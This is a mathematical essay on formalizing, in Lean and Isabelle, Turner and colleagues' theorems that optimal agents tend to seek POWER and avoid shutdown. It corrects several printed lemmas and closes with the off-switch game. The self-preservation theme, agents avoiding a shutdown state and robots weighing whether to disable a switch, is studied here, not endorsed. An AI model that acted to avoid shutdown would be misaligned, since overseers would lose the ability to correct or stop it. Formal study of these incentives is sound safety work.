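For Left and Right, let φ exchange Left with Right and Left′ with Right′. It turns staying in Left into staying in Right, and alternating from Left into alternating from Right. "Move and stay" from Right has no counterpart from Left, so both parts apply. A reward function that gives 1 to Left and Left′ and 0 elsewhere favours Left, but applying φ to it gives one that favours Right. Turner and colleagues misprint the function for "move and stay" as 1/(1 − γ) visits to Right′ alone, which is impossible because every run from Right begins with a visit to Right.

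The copy of "alternate" is dominated in F(Right), which the condition allows because the copies can be any functions in F(s). The condition also ignores dominated functions of s′, the state with fewer options. Suppose a state Fork offers only "stay" and "move for good". F(Fork) has two functions, so it cannot contain a copy of all three from Right, but it does contain a copy of the two non-dominated ones. Fork therefore has at least as much POWER as Right for most distributions, and Right also has at least as much as Fork for most distributions.

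In slightly simplified Lean, with P π for the transition matrix of policy π, a statement for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1 is:

```
visits π s     :=  fun γ t => ∑' n, γ^n * (P π ^ n) s t
F s            :=  {visits π s | π : S → A}
nonDom s       :=  {f ∈ F s | ∃ γ ∈ (0,1), ∃ r,
                     ∀ f' ∈ F s, f' ≠ f → f' γ ⬝ r < f γ ⬝ r}
later π s γ    :=  fun t => (1 - γ) * ∑' n, γ^n * (P π ^ (n+1)) s t
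POWER D s γ    :=  ∫ r, (max over π of later π s γ ⬝ r) ∂D

theorem more_options (hφ : φ * φ = 1)
  (h : ∀ f ∈ nonDom s', permute φ f ∈ F s) :
  ∀ γ ∈ (0,1), HoldsForMost boundedDists
    (fun D => POWER D s γ) (fun D => POWER D s' γ)
```

The function "later" gives the rescaled visits after step 0, as in the last column of the table. It equals (1 − γ)/γ times the difference between f(γ) and the initial visit, but its definition does not divide by γ. If a formalizer copied the printed formula and let γ range from 0 to 1 inclusive, every state would have POWER 0 at γ = 0 and γ = 1, because (1 − γ)/γ is 0 in Lean at both values. The proposition would be true there only because 0 = 0. With "later", POWER is correct at γ = 0, where it depends only on the next state, but is still 0 at γ = 1.

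The hypothesis h compares functions of γ. The printed definition of a copy is looser because it compares the sets of vectors separately at each γ, so a function could in principle match one function at some discount rates and a different one at others. The two versions are equivalent for visit distribution functions. Since F(s) contains finitely many functions, one of them would have to match at infinitely many discount rates, and two rational functions that agree at infinitely many points are equal.

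Bounded support ensures that the average exists, but rewards with finite means would be enough. A formalizer could prove this stronger version with little extra work. Unlike the printed proposition, it would cover the normal distribution that Turner and colleagues use to illustrate orbits.

### The proof at a fixed discount rate

Most of the proof is about finite sets of vectors and doesn't involve MDPs. For a finite set X and a distribution D, let m(X, D) be the average of the largest dot product x·r over x in X, when r is drawn from D. Suppose φ is an involution and B contains every non-dominated vector in A after it has been relabelled by φ. The aim is to show that m(B, D) ≥ m(A, D) for most D.

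Dropping the dominated vectors from A must not change the maximum. It doesn't, because for every r, some non-dominated vector attains the maximum (Lemma E.10). Turner and colleagues prove the lemma by moving r slightly and noting that ties have probability 0 under a continuous distribution. A formal proof can avoid probability. Among the vectors that attain the maximum for r, take the longest and call it x. Any other vector x′ that attains the maximum is no longer than x. Since |x − x′|² is positive, 2(x·x′) < |x|² + |x′|² ≤ 2|x|², and so x′·x < x·x. Adding a small enough multiple of x to r therefore makes x strictly better than every vector it was tied with and keeps it ahead of the vectors that were already worse.

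Relabelling the vectors and the rewards in the same way must not change the average either. This is Lemma E.17, or m(X, D) = m(φ·X, φ·D) in the present notation. The printed proof changes variables inside an integral and includes the determinant of the permutation matrix. The determinant is harmless because its absolute value is 1, but it is not needed, since φ·D is by definition the image of D. It would appear in a change of variables for ordinary volume, for which Degenne cites a Lean formalization. Both libraries have the rule for integrating over an image measure (integral_map in Mathlib, integral_distr in Isabelle). The rest of the proof only reorders the finite sum in each dot product.

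Together, these two facts give an inequality for every D with bounded support:

m(A, D) = m(ND(A), D) = m(φ·ND(A), φ·D) ≤ m(B, φ·D)

Here ND(A) is the set of non-dominated vectors in A, and the last step holds because B contains all of φ·ND(A). Now suppose that D is an unfavourable case, with m(B, D) < m(A, D). Applying the inequality to φ·D and then to D gives

m(A, φ·D) ≤ m(B, φ·φ·D) = m(B, D) < m(A, D) ≤ m(B, φ·D).

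So φ turns every unfavourable case into a favourable one, and the counting lemma gives the result. Only the middle equality requires φ to be its own inverse. The result is the first half of Lemma E.24. Turner and colleagues prove it with an increasing function g applied to each maximum, but POWER needs only g(x) = x.

### Two false lemmas

The second part of the proposition depends on the other half of Lemma E.24. If B has a non-dominated vector outside the copy, that vector should raise the average, provided it is strictly best with positive probability. Turner and colleagues derive this from two lemmas that are both false as printed.

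According to Lemma E.20, if a distribution's support contains a cube [b, c]ⁿ, with one coordinate per state, then every non-dominated vector is strictly best with positive probability. This fails in an environment with one state, the one-entry vectors 1 and 2, and a reward that is uniform between 1 and 2. The vector 1 is non-dominated because it is strictly best for the reward −1, where −1 > −2. But it is never best for a reward r between 1 and 2, because 2r > r. With A = {2}, B = {1, 2} and the identity permutation, the strict inequality in Lemma E.24 becomes 3 < 3.

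The proof takes a reward vector for which x is strictly best, rescales it and adds a constant to every coordinate so that it fits into the cube. Adding a constant c raises x·r by c times the sum of x's coordinates, which can change which vector is best if the vectors have different coordinate sums. Lemma E.20 therefore needs the hypothesis that these sums are equal. Visit distributions satisfy it because their coordinates sum to 1/(1 − γ) at a given γ, and so do the rescaled vectors in POWER, whose coordinates sum to 1.

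Lemma E.22 states that if rewards are independent and share a continuous distribution X, the support of their joint distribution contains a cube. The reason given is that X "must have support on some open interval". The paper defines "continuous" as absolutely continuous, meaning that X has a density, but the support of such a distribution need not contain an interval. One counterexample is the uniform distribution on a variant of the Cantor set. This set is built from the interval from 0 to 1 by removing an open interval of length 1/4 from the middle, then 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, 1/64 from each of the next four, and so on. The removed intervals have total length 1/2, so the remaining set also has length 1/2, but it contains no interval. The uniform distribution on it has a density of 2 on the set and 0 elsewhere.

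Proposition 6.6 holds despite both errors, because one suitable distribution is enough to refute the reverse inequality. Independent uniform rewards work, since their support is a cube and visit distributions have equal sums. Making the rewards uniform between −1 and 1 simplifies the proof, because any reward vector then fits into the cube after rescaling alone, and equal sums are no longer needed.

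Turner and colleagues also make a stronger claim than the proposition, that the inequality is strict for all independent, identically distributed rewards with a continuous and bounded distribution. The stronger claim is true for vectors with equal sums, but it needs a different proof, which can use Lebesgue's density theorem. The theorem gives points x around which X's possible values fill almost all of any short enough interval. With equal sums, the reward vectors that make a given non-dominated vector strictly best take up the same positive share of every cube centred on (x, x, …, x). In a small enough cube, the set of these reward vectors that X can produce therefore has positive probability.

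### Moving between discount rates

The argument so far applies to sets of vectors at one discount rate, but the definition of F_nd(s) allows each function to be strictly best at a different discount rate. The proof must therefore show that the non-dominated functions attain the maximum at whichever γ the proposition uses.

The main tool is Proposition E.30, which transfers a decision problem from one discount rate to another. Let V be the optimal values for rewards r at discount rate γ. For another discount rate γ*, define new rewards by

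r*(s) = V(s) − γ* · max over actions a of [ expected V at the next state ]

This is the Bellman equation solved for the reward, so V satisfies the Bellman equation for r* at γ*. That equation has only one solution, so V is also the optimal value function for r* at γ*. An action is optimal in either problem if it maximizes the expected V at the next state, so the two problems have the same optimal policies. For the On/Off machine with γ = ½, V is 8/3 at On and 4 at Off. Moving to γ* = 0.9 gives rewards of −1/3 at On and 2/5 at Off, and pressing stop is still optimal at On.

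Lemma E.32 uses this to show that a function f is non-dominated if and only if its vector at every γ between 0 and 1 is non-dominated among the vectors there. The proof of one direction transfers the reward function for which f is strictly best. It also needs a lemma for joining two policies, because a policy can be optimal from s without being optimal in states that it never reaches. Turner and colleagues justify the other direction by the definition alone, but two different functions could share a vector at some γ, so a formal proof should pick a γ at which all the functions in F(s) have different vectors.

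Such a γ exists because the entries of f(γ) are rational functions of γ, and finitely many distinct rational functions agree at only finitely many points. This is Lemma E.4, whose printed proof contains two slips. It uses a transition matrix with one column for each starting state, but the equation for the values needs the transpose of that matrix. It also applies Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of a linear system using determinants, to the inverse of the system's matrix instead of the matrix itself. For the machine that always presses stop, the printed formula gives a value of 3/4 at On, while the corrected formula gives 8/3. The lemma is still true, because the determinants are polynomials in γ with or without the corrections.

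Lemma E.33 identifies the vectors of the non-dominated functions at a given γ with the non-dominated vectors at that γ. Its proof cites Lemma E.32, which requires non-domination at every discount rate, but one half of the claim assumes only that a vector x is non-dominated at a single γ. This gap can be closed as follows.

1. Take rewards for which x is strictly best at γ, and transfer them to a γ* at which all the functions have different vectors.
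2. The functions that pass through x at γ are now exactly the best ones at γ*.
3. By the argument for Lemma E.10, a small change to the rewards makes one of these functions strictly best.
4. That function is non-dominated, and its vector at γ is x.

This implies Lemma E.34, which states that V*(s) is the maximum of f(γ)·r over the non-dominated functions alone. The paper includes γ = 0 in this lemma although Lemma E.33 does not cover it. At γ = 0, every function gives the same vector, which represents a single visit to s, so any of them attains the maximum.

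For the second part of the proposition, the leftover function's vector at the chosen γ must also differ from the vector of every function in the copy. The printed proof cites Lemma E.32 for this too, but the step requires Lemma E.47, which appears slightly later and shows that a non-dominated function never shares a vector with another function from the same state.

### Discount rates 0 and 1

Turner and colleagues define POWER by a formula for γ strictly between 0 and 1, and by a limit at γ = 0 and γ = 1. In the example with uniform rewards, at every γ, Off has POWER 1/2 and Right has 2/3. Left has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1.

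The limits exist because the entries of (1 − γ)f(γ) are rational functions of γ that stay between 0 and 1. A rational function with a pole at γ = 1 would be unbounded near that point, so any factor of 1 − γ in the denominator must cancel. By Lemma 5.3, POWER changes at a bounded rate as γ ranges from 0 to 1. Lemma E.45 then uses the dominated convergence theorem, which both libraries have, to move the limit inside the average.

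A "most" statement does not automatically carry over to a limit. An orbit could split two against two for every γ below 1 while the differences in the two favourable cases shrink to 0, leaving two unfavourable cases and two ties. Turner and colleagues get around this by showing that dominated vectors remain unnecessary in the limit. There is a shorter way. For every D and every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the proof already gives

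POWER of s′ under D ≤ POWER of s under φ·D.

Taking a limit in γ preserves weak inequalities, so this one also holds at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The reversal argument and the counting lemma then apply there unchanged.

The second part of the proposition is false at γ = 0 and γ = 1. At γ = 0, only the next state matters, and Left and Right can each reach two states in one step, so neither has more POWER than the other. At γ = 1, an extra option adds no POWER if it only lets the agent visit another state on its way to the same final state.

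### What the libraries contain

The table applies the three marks (present, unsuitable, absent) to everything above.

| Item | Needed for | Lean | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of finitely many dot products | statement | present | present |
| Image of a distribution under a permutation | statement | present | present |
| Visit distribution functions | statement | unsuitable: matrix powers and infinite sums | unsuitable: state distributions at each step |
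| Non-domination, copies | statement | absent | absent |
| POWER, including its limits | statement | absent | absent |
| Dropping dominated vectors (E.10) | proof | absent | absent |
| Invariance under permutation (E.17) | proof | present as a general rule | present as a general rule |
| Expectation lemma (E.24) | proof | absent | absent |
| Visits are rational in γ (E.4) | proof | unsuitable: Cramer's rule | unsuitable: Cramer's rule |
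| Transfer between discount rates (E.30) | proof | absent | unsuitable: one fixed discount rate |
| Non-domination at each γ (E.32–E.34) | proof | absent | absent |
| Dominated convergence | proof | present | present |

Isabelle is ahead of Lean on the lemmas that involve MDPs. Proposition E.30 depends mainly on the uniqueness theorem for the Bellman optimality equation, which Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove in Isabelle. A formalizer could also avoid the slips in Lemma E.4 by starting from their matrix formula for the value of a stationary policy (lemma ν-stationary-inv).

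Their locale fixes one reward function and one discount rate, but Proposition E.30 relates two of each, so a formalizer would have to instantiate the locale twice on the same transitions and compare the results. Visit distribution functions are easier to formalize because the underlying locale, discrete-MDP, has neither rewards nor a discount rate. It already defines Xn′ p s n, the distribution of the state after n steps under policy p from state s. Multiplying its probabilities by γⁿ and summing over n gives f(γ), with γ as an ordinary variable.

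## When an action is probably optimal, and why average reward is harder

POWER describes how well placed an agent is in a state, but what an optimal agent does there depends on its reward function. Turner and colleagues therefore also consider the probability that a given action is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. This probability needs its own definitions, which are hardest to get right at discount rates near 1, where the distant future matters most.

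The five states from the previous section are part of an eight-state environment. From Start, the agent can go to Off, to a left junction or to a right junction. The left junction leads to Left or Left′, and the right junction leads to Right or Right′.

### Optimal policies at each discount rate

For a reward function R and a discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1, let Π*(R, γ) be the set of policies with one fixed action per state that achieve the highest possible value from every state. This set can change with γ. Suppose the left junction has reward 3, Off has reward 1, and all other states have reward 0. From Start, going left earns 3γ in total and going to Off earns γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). These totals are equal at γ = 2/3. At Start, only going left is optimal when γ < 2/3, only going to Off is optimal when γ > 2/3, and both are optimal when γ = 2/3.

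Turner and colleagues define Π*(R, 0) and Π*(R, 1) as limits. A finite set of policies converges only if it stops changing, so Π*(R, 1) is the set that Π*(R, γ) equals for all γ close enough to 1. In the example, the policies in this set go to Off. Putting γ = 1 into the value formula in Lean would give the opposite answer. Lean would treat the infinite number of visits to Off as 0, so going to Off would be worth 0 and going left would be worth 3.

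In slightly simplified Lean, with `visits` as in the previous section, the definitions are:

```
optimal R γ      :=  {π | ∀ s σ, visits σ s γ ⬝ R ≤ visits π s γ ⬝ R}
optimalAt1 R     :=  {π | ∀ᶠ γ in 𝓝[<] 1, π ∈ optimal R γ}
optProb D s a γ  :=  D {R | ∃ π ∈ optimal R γ, π s = a}
```

The notation ∀ᶠ γ in 𝓝[<] 1 means "for all γ below 1 and close enough to it". A limit defined this way cannot take a placeholder value. But if the optimal set kept changing as γ approached 1, `optimalAt1` could be empty, so someone has to prove that the set eventually stops changing.

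### Finitely many switches

The proof compares the values of two policies in the same state. As explained earlier, each value is a quotient of two polynomials in the discount rate γ, and the denominator is nonzero whenever 0 ≤ γ < 1. The difference between the two values is therefore 0 either at every discount rate in this range or at only finitely many.

There are finitely many states and pairs of policies, so only finitely many discount rates are exceptions. By the intermediate value theorem, no difference changes sign between two neighbouring exceptions, so the optimal set is constant there. It is also constant after the last exception, which is what `optimalAt1` needs.

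Both libraries have the intermediate value theorem and a proof that a non-zero polynomial has finitely many roots. In Lean, one can prove that the values are quotients of polynomials by treating I − γP as a matrix of polynomials and using Mathlib's adjugate identity, which expresses a matrix's inverse through determinants.

The corresponding result in the paper, Lemma E.35, also bounds the number of values Π*(R, γ) can take. The bound is (2|S| + 1) times the number of pairs of visit distribution functions, where |S| is the number of states and the pairs are summed over all starting states. If every state has only one visit distribution function, there are no pairs, so the bound is 0 even though the optimal set still has one value. The proof counts changes in the optimal set rather than the values it takes, and one crossing can produce three values, as the crossing at 2/3 does. No later result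 depends on the bound, so a formal version should claim only that the number of values is finite.

The last switch can occur arbitrarily close to 1. If the left junction has reward M > 1 instead of 3, the switch is at γ = 1 − 1/M. So no single discount rate is close enough to 1 for all reward functions.

### Optimality probability

The optimality probability of action a in state s is the probability, when R is drawn from a distribution D, that some policy in Π*(R, γ) takes a in s. For a set F of visit distribution functions from s, it is the probability that some optimal policy has its visit distribution function in F. One such policy is enough, so tied actions all count as optimal, and the probabilities of the actions in a state can add up to more than 1. If every reward function drawn from D is constant, every action has optimality probability 1.

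With independent uniform rewards, ties have probability 0. The probabilities at Start are then:

| Action at Start | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| off | 1/3 | 113/480, about 0.24 |
| left | 1/3 | 141/480, about 0.29 |
| right | 1/3 | 226/480, about 0.47 |

At γ = 0 the agent goes to whichever of the three next states has the largest reward. At γ = 1 it compares the best long-run average reward from each state. For Off, this is Off's reward. For Left, it is the larger of Left's reward and the average of Left's and Left′'s rewards. For Right, it is the larger of Right's and Right′'s rewards. A formalizer could use these six numbers as tests.

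### Joining two policies

The proofs replace optimality probability with a simpler quantity, the probability that the best function in F is at least as good as every other function from s. Lemma E.37 states that the two are equal. This requires that whenever a function in F is best from s, some policy that is optimal from every state has its visit distribution function in F.

A policy can be optimal from a state s but not from others. Suppose Off has reward 10, Right′ has reward 1, and all other states have reward 0. One policy goes straight from Start to Off, but would stay in Right if it were there. It is optimal from Start. From Right it earns 0 per step, when it could earn 1 per step by moving to Right′, so it is not in Π*(R, γ). Changing its action at Right makes it optimal there without changing what happens from Start.

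To get from a policy that is best from s to one that is optimal from every state, the printed proof of Lemma E.37 relies only on Lemma E.1, by which a policy is optimal exactly when its visits are optimal from every state. The missing step is a lemma for joining two policies:

Let 0 < γ < 1, let π achieve the optimal value V* from s, and let σ be optimal from every state. Let C be the set of states that π can reach from s, including s. Let π′ act like π in C and like σ elsewhere. Then π′ is optimal from every state, and π′ and π have the same visit distribution function from s.

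1. Let gap(t) be V*(t) minus the value of π at t. It is never negative. By the two Bellman equations, gap(t) is at least γ times the expected gap at the next state under π.
2. If gap(t) = 0, the gap must therefore also be 0 in every state that π can reach from t in one step. Since gap(s) = 0, it is 0 throughout C.
3. In C, V* therefore satisfies the Bellman equation for π. Outside C, it satisfies the one for σ. So V* satisfies the Bellman equation for π′ in every state. That equation has only one solution, so the value of π′ is V*.
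4. From s, π never leaves C, so π′ takes the same actions and makes the same visits.

Step 2 needs γ > 0. Everything else is in the Isabelle entry by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, and TorchLean's contraction theorem gives uniqueness in Lean. Turner and colleagues make the same construction more briefly in the proof of Lemma E.50, where they treat the probability for an action as a special case of the probability for a set F. The construction belongs before Lemma E.37.

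### The limit of the probabilities

By Proposition E.36, the optimality probability at γ = 1 is the limit of the probabilities as γ approaches 1 from below. For each reward function, the optimal set stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the reward function, so this fact alone does not prove the proposition. For example, let the reward M at the left junction be 2, 4, 8, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …, and keep the other rewards as before. Going to Off is optimal when M ≤ 1/(1 − γ), which has probability 7/8 at γ = 0.9 and 63/64 at γ = 0.99, and tends to 1.

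Turner and colleagues let δ(γ) be the probability that the optimal set differs from Π*(R, 1) for at least one discount rate between γ and 1. This probability bounds the error, and they argue that it tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. But the event is a union over uncountably many discount rates. A union of measurable sets is guaranteed to be measurable only if it is countable, and the proof does not address whether this one is measurable. An independent check of the paper found this gap.

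Mathlib assigns every set a measure, which for a non-measurable set is the infimum of the measures of the measurable sets that contain it. The definition of δ would compile, but the theorem needed to show that δ tends to 0 requires measurability. Isabelle assigns measure 0 to a non-measurable set, so the bound on the error could not be proved there without first proving that the set is measurable.

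The event is in fact measurable. It can be written with polynomial inequalities and quantifiers over the real numbers, and the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem turns any such description into one without quantifiers. There is an easier repair that never mentions the union:

1. Choose discount rates γ₁, γ₂, … that tend to 1. Let Aₙ be the set of reward functions for which some optimal policy at γₙ has its visit distribution function in F, and let A be the corresponding set for Π*(R, 1).
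2. Each Aₙ is measurable, because finitely many linear inequalities in the rewards describe it.
3. For each reward function R, the optimal set is constant near 1. So for all large enough n, R is in Aₙ exactly when it is in A.
4. The indicator function of Aₙ, which is 1 on Aₙ and 0 elsewhere, therefore converges to that of A at every R. In particular, A is measurable. The indicators never exceed 1, so by dominated convergence their integrals, the probabilities of Aₙ, converge to the probability of A.

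The proof of Lemma E.50 uses this argument for actions, so the paper already contains the repair, though not where Proposition E.36 needs it.

The repair takes a few lines in Lean. Mathlib's *Pointwise convergence of indicator functions* proves step 3, that indicators converge at every point exactly when membership eventually agrees at every point. Mathlib's *Results about indicator functions, their integrals, and measures* contains `tendsto_measure_of_tendsto_indicator`, which proves step 4. For Isabelle, Hölzl lists dominated convergence among the available theorems about integrals.

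### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. Here, the options of a are the visit distribution functions of policies that take a in s. The reach of a is the set of states that the agent may visit after taking a in s. The proposition assumes that the options of a contain a copy of all the options of a′, via an involution φ of the states. Its conclusion has two parts, both stated for every γ from 0 to 1.

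- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high after a as after a′, for most distributions with bounded support.
- If the agent can get from s into the reach of a or a′ only by taking, in s, one of these actions or an action with the same transition probabilities, then the optimality probability of a is at least that of a′, for most distributions.

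If, in addition, a has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse "most" statements fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

At Start, "right" has six options and "left" has four. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right maps the four left options to four of the right options. One of the other two right options, going directly to Right′ and staying there, is non-dominated, so all parts of the proposition apply.

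The no-return condition in the first part is needed because policies are fixed. An agent that came back to s would have to take a′ again, so the options of a′ would omit some of what the agent could do from the next state. The condition in the second part ensures that rearranging the rewards does not improve the other alternatives. This matters because an action is optimal only if it is at least as good as every alternative, whereas POWER involves only the states being compared.

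Turner and colleagues prove the second part through several lemmas about three sets of vectors, but a direct argument is shorter. Like them, we first change φ so that it leaves every state outside the two reaches in place. Let r be a reward vector for which a′ is optimal at s, with optimal value v. We then rearrange the rewards by φ.

- The best option of a′ has a copy among the options of a, and this copy is now worth v.
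- Each option of a′ is now worth what its copy was worth before, which was at most v.
- The options of other actions visit none of the states whose rewards moved, so they are still worth at most v.
- Options of a outside the copy may be worth more than v, but then a is still optimal.

So a is optimal for the rearranged rewards, and the optimality probability of a′ under D is at most that of a under φ·D. The counting lemma and the reversal argument used for POWER then give the result for γ strictly between 0 and 1. Proposition E.36 extends the inequality to γ = 0 and γ = 1.

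The direct argument also avoids a gap that an independent check found in the printed proof. That proof applies a lemma about the non-dominated options of a′ but states the conclusion for all options of a′. The probability of optimality can differ between these two sets when there are ties. Suppose one action flips a coin between two final states, and two other actions each lead with certainty to a different one of those states. The coin flip is never strictly best, so its set of non-dominated options is empty, and the probability for that set is 0. But if all rewards are always equal, the coin flip is optimal with probability 1.

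The proposition does not apply to the choice between "off" and "right". Going to Off takes one step, while every state on the right where the agent can stay is two steps away, so the option of "off" has no copy among those of "right". Turner and colleagues say such symmetries are hard to satisfy. Their remaining theorems do not depend on how long the agent takes to get where it ends up.

### Recurrent state distributions

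Multiplying a visit distribution function by 1 − γ makes its entries sum to 1. As γ approaches 1, the scaled function converges to the policy's recurrent state distribution from the given starting state, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. Start has six such distributions. Four come from staying in Off, Left, Right or Right′, and two come from alternating on the left or on the right. Only the distribution from alternating on the right is dominated.

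The limit exists because the entries are bounded rational functions of γ. Lean and Isabelle both have an operator that returns the limit of a function, but it returns an unspecified value if no limit exists, so a formalizer should prove existence before using the operator in a definition. Another theorem is needed to show that this limit equals the limit, as n grows, of the average distribution over the first n steps. None of the proofs depends on that theorem, but it would confirm that the definition describes a share of time.

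The average reward of a policy is the dot product of its recurrent state distribution with r. An average-optimal policy achieves the highest average reward from every state. Every policy in Π*(R, 1) is average-optimal, but not every average-optimal policy is in Π*(R, 1). Suppose the right junction has reward 5, Off and Right have reward 1, and the rest have 0. Going to Off and going to Right both average 1 per step, so both are average-optimal. But for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, going right earns 4γ more discounted reward because the agent collects the junction's reward of 5 on the way, so every policy in Π*(R, 1) goes right at Start.

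For a set D of recurrent state distributions from s, the average optimality probability is the probability that some average-optimal policy has its distribution from s in D. Equation 216 in the proof of Theorem 6.13 replaces this with a comparison of vectors, without justification. As in Lemma E.37, the step requires joining two policies, but the earlier proof does not work here because it relied on the Bellman equation having only one solution. The average reward g of a policy satisfies g(t) = expected g at the next state, but that equation has other solutions, including every constant function.

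An independent check showed how to avoid this by using discount rates below 1. Let π have the best average reward from s, let σ be average-optimal, and define C and π′ as before.

1. The optimal discounted value at t is at least the reward there plus γ times the expected optimal value after π's action. Multiplying by 1 − γ and letting γ tend to 1 shows that the best average reward at t is at least its expected value at the next state under π. As before, π therefore achieves the best average reward throughout C.
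2. Outside C, π′ and σ take the same actions. The difference between their discounted values at t is therefore γ times the expected difference at the next state, so no difference outside C can be larger in size than the largest one inside C.
3. Inside C, π′ and σ have the same average reward, so the difference multiplied by 1 − γ tends to 0. By step 2 the same is true outside C, so π′ has the best average reward everywhere.

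Arguments about average reward have gone wrong elsewhere too. Zhang mentions a peer-reviewed paper on learning algorithms for average reward. Later researchers described its main convergence argument as a pseudoproof.

Neither library has much of this theory ready to use.

| Item | Needed for | Lean | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies for given R and γ | statement | unsuitable: optimal action values | unsuitable: one fixed R and γ |
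| Limits at 0 and 1, optimality probability | statement | absent | absent |
| Recurrent state distributions | statement | unsuitable: stationary distributions | unsuitable: stationary distributions |
| Average-optimal policies | statement | absent | absent |
| Joining lemma, both versions | proof | absent | absent |
| Roots of polynomials, intermediate values | proof | present | present |
| Convergence of probabilities | proof | present | present |

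Stationary distributions are unsuitable because an agent that can shut down may have several. Hölzl also treats the recurrent states of a single chain, which would help prove that a recurrent state distribution gives the share of time spent in each state.

### Shutdown as one end state among several

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets D and D′ of recurrent state distributions from the same state s. It has two hypotheses:

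- D contains a copy of D′.
- The distributions in D and D′ have no state in common with any other non-dominated distribution from s.

Then the average optimality probability of D is at least that of D′ for most distributions over reward functions. If D also has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse statement fails.

The direct argument for Proposition 6.9 also works here, with recurrent state distributions as the options. The hypothesis about common states again keeps the rearrangement from improving the alternatives, and it is necessary. Suppose Start led only to Off and to the left side, and compare staying in Left with staying in Off. Each set has one member, and exchanging Off and Left makes one a copy of the other. But alternating between Left and Left′ is a third option that shares a state with staying in Left. With independent uniform rewards, staying in Off is best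 with probability 5/12 and staying in Left with probability 1/3. Because this distribution is exchangeable, it is false that staying in Left is at least as likely to be best as staying in Off for most distributions.

The theorem can compare Off with the right side in the full environment because the junction does not appear in any recurrent state distribution. Proposition 6.9 could not make this comparison.

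Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. Suppose that from s the agent can reach, with certainty, at least two such states, one of which is x. Then for most distributions, ending somewhere other than x is at least as likely to be optimal for average reward as ending in x. If there is a third such state, the same claim with the two options swapped is false.

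Let x be Off. The reward functions that give 1 to one of the eight states and 0 to the others form an orbit with eight members.

| State with reward 1 | Where an average-optimal agent from Start ends |
|---|---|
| Off | Off |
| Left, Right or Right′ | that state |
| Left′ | alternating between Left and Left′ |
| Start or either junction | anywhere |

Off is the only best end in one case, some other end is better in four, and three are ties. An agent cannot leave Off, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter Off. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. The conclusion is weaker for states the agent can leave, because a robot that tends not to stay forever in the middle of a room may still pass through it.

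The corollary treats all end states alike, so it also shows, for example, that the agent tends not to end in Right. Its implications for shutdown depend on how the modeller represents shutdown. If ten final states represented ten different ways of being switched off, the corollary would cover each one separately, but not all ten together. In the example, Theorem 6.13 would then imply that, for most distributions, being switched off is at least as likely to be best as staying in Right or Right′.

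Chance events can also keep the corollary from applying. If every route to the left or right carried a 1% risk of permanent breakdown, no policy could reach those end states with certainty. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the required symmetries hard to satisfy.

They leave the link between average optimality and optimality at discount rates near 1 to future work. The repaired Proposition E.36 gives part of it. If ties in average reward have probability 0 under D, then Π*(R, 1) and the average-optimal policies almost surely lead to the same long-run behaviour. So as γ approaches 1, the probability that a given long-run behaviour is optimal at γ tends to its average optimality probability. How close γ must be to 1 depends on D, as the example with the reward M shows.

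### More POWER, but less often optimal

Proposition B.1 shows that actions leading to states with more POWER are not always more likely to be optimal. The following environment gives the same numbers as the one in the paper. States A, B and C form a row. The agent can stay in any of them, and it can move from A to B and from B to C, but not back. From a separate starting state, it can enter at A or at B. The rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

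| | Enter at A | Enter at B |
|---|---|---|
| POWER of the next state at γ = 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Optimality probability at γ = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average optimality probability | 1 | 2/3 |

The agent can end in any of three states from A but only two from B, so with uniform rewards the largest reward it can reach averages 3/4 from A and 2/3 from B. But entering at A is better only if A has the largest reward, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise, going through A delays the agent by one step. With rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in A, B and C, an agent with γ near 1 loses about 0.7 in total by entering at A instead of B.

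A one-step delay does not change POWER at γ = 1, but it affects Π*(R, 1), because even a small loss makes an action suboptimal. Unlike POWER, optimality probability depends only on which action is best, not on how large the rewards are. Since the distribution here is exchangeable, the example also refutes the version of the claim for most distributions. Turner and colleagues state this as Proposition B.4.

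The last row of the table is not in the paper. An agent that enters at A can still reach whichever state has the largest reward, and the delay doesn't affect its average reward, so entering at A is always average-optimal. Someone who formalized this example with average-optimal policies instead of Π*(R, 1) would get probabilities of 1 and 2/3, so the example would no longer prove Proposition B.1.

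## The off-switch game, from one decision to hidden information

Unlike the theorems about POWER, the off-switch game includes a human, who can switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for that human. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether such a robot has any reason to disable the switch. Their main theorem needs far fewer definitions than the theorems about POWER. Later versions of the game also hide information from the human, which requires more definitions.

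### One decision

The robot is considering an action whose utility for the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, which is a probability distribution on the real numbers. The robot has three moves:

- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- wait and let the human decide, which yields U if the human approves and 0 if the human presses the switch.

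The human's policy is a function π, where π(u) is the probability of approving when U = u. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human approves when U ≥ 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so π(U)·U = max(U, 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ ≥ 0 for a rational human, and that Δ > 0 if the robot assigns positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

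Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot has a reason to protect its off switch only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human approved with a fixed probability p whatever U was, waiting would be worth p·E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

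### The proof, in mathematics and in Lean

The weak inequality compares the expectation of a maximum with the maximum of an expectation:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

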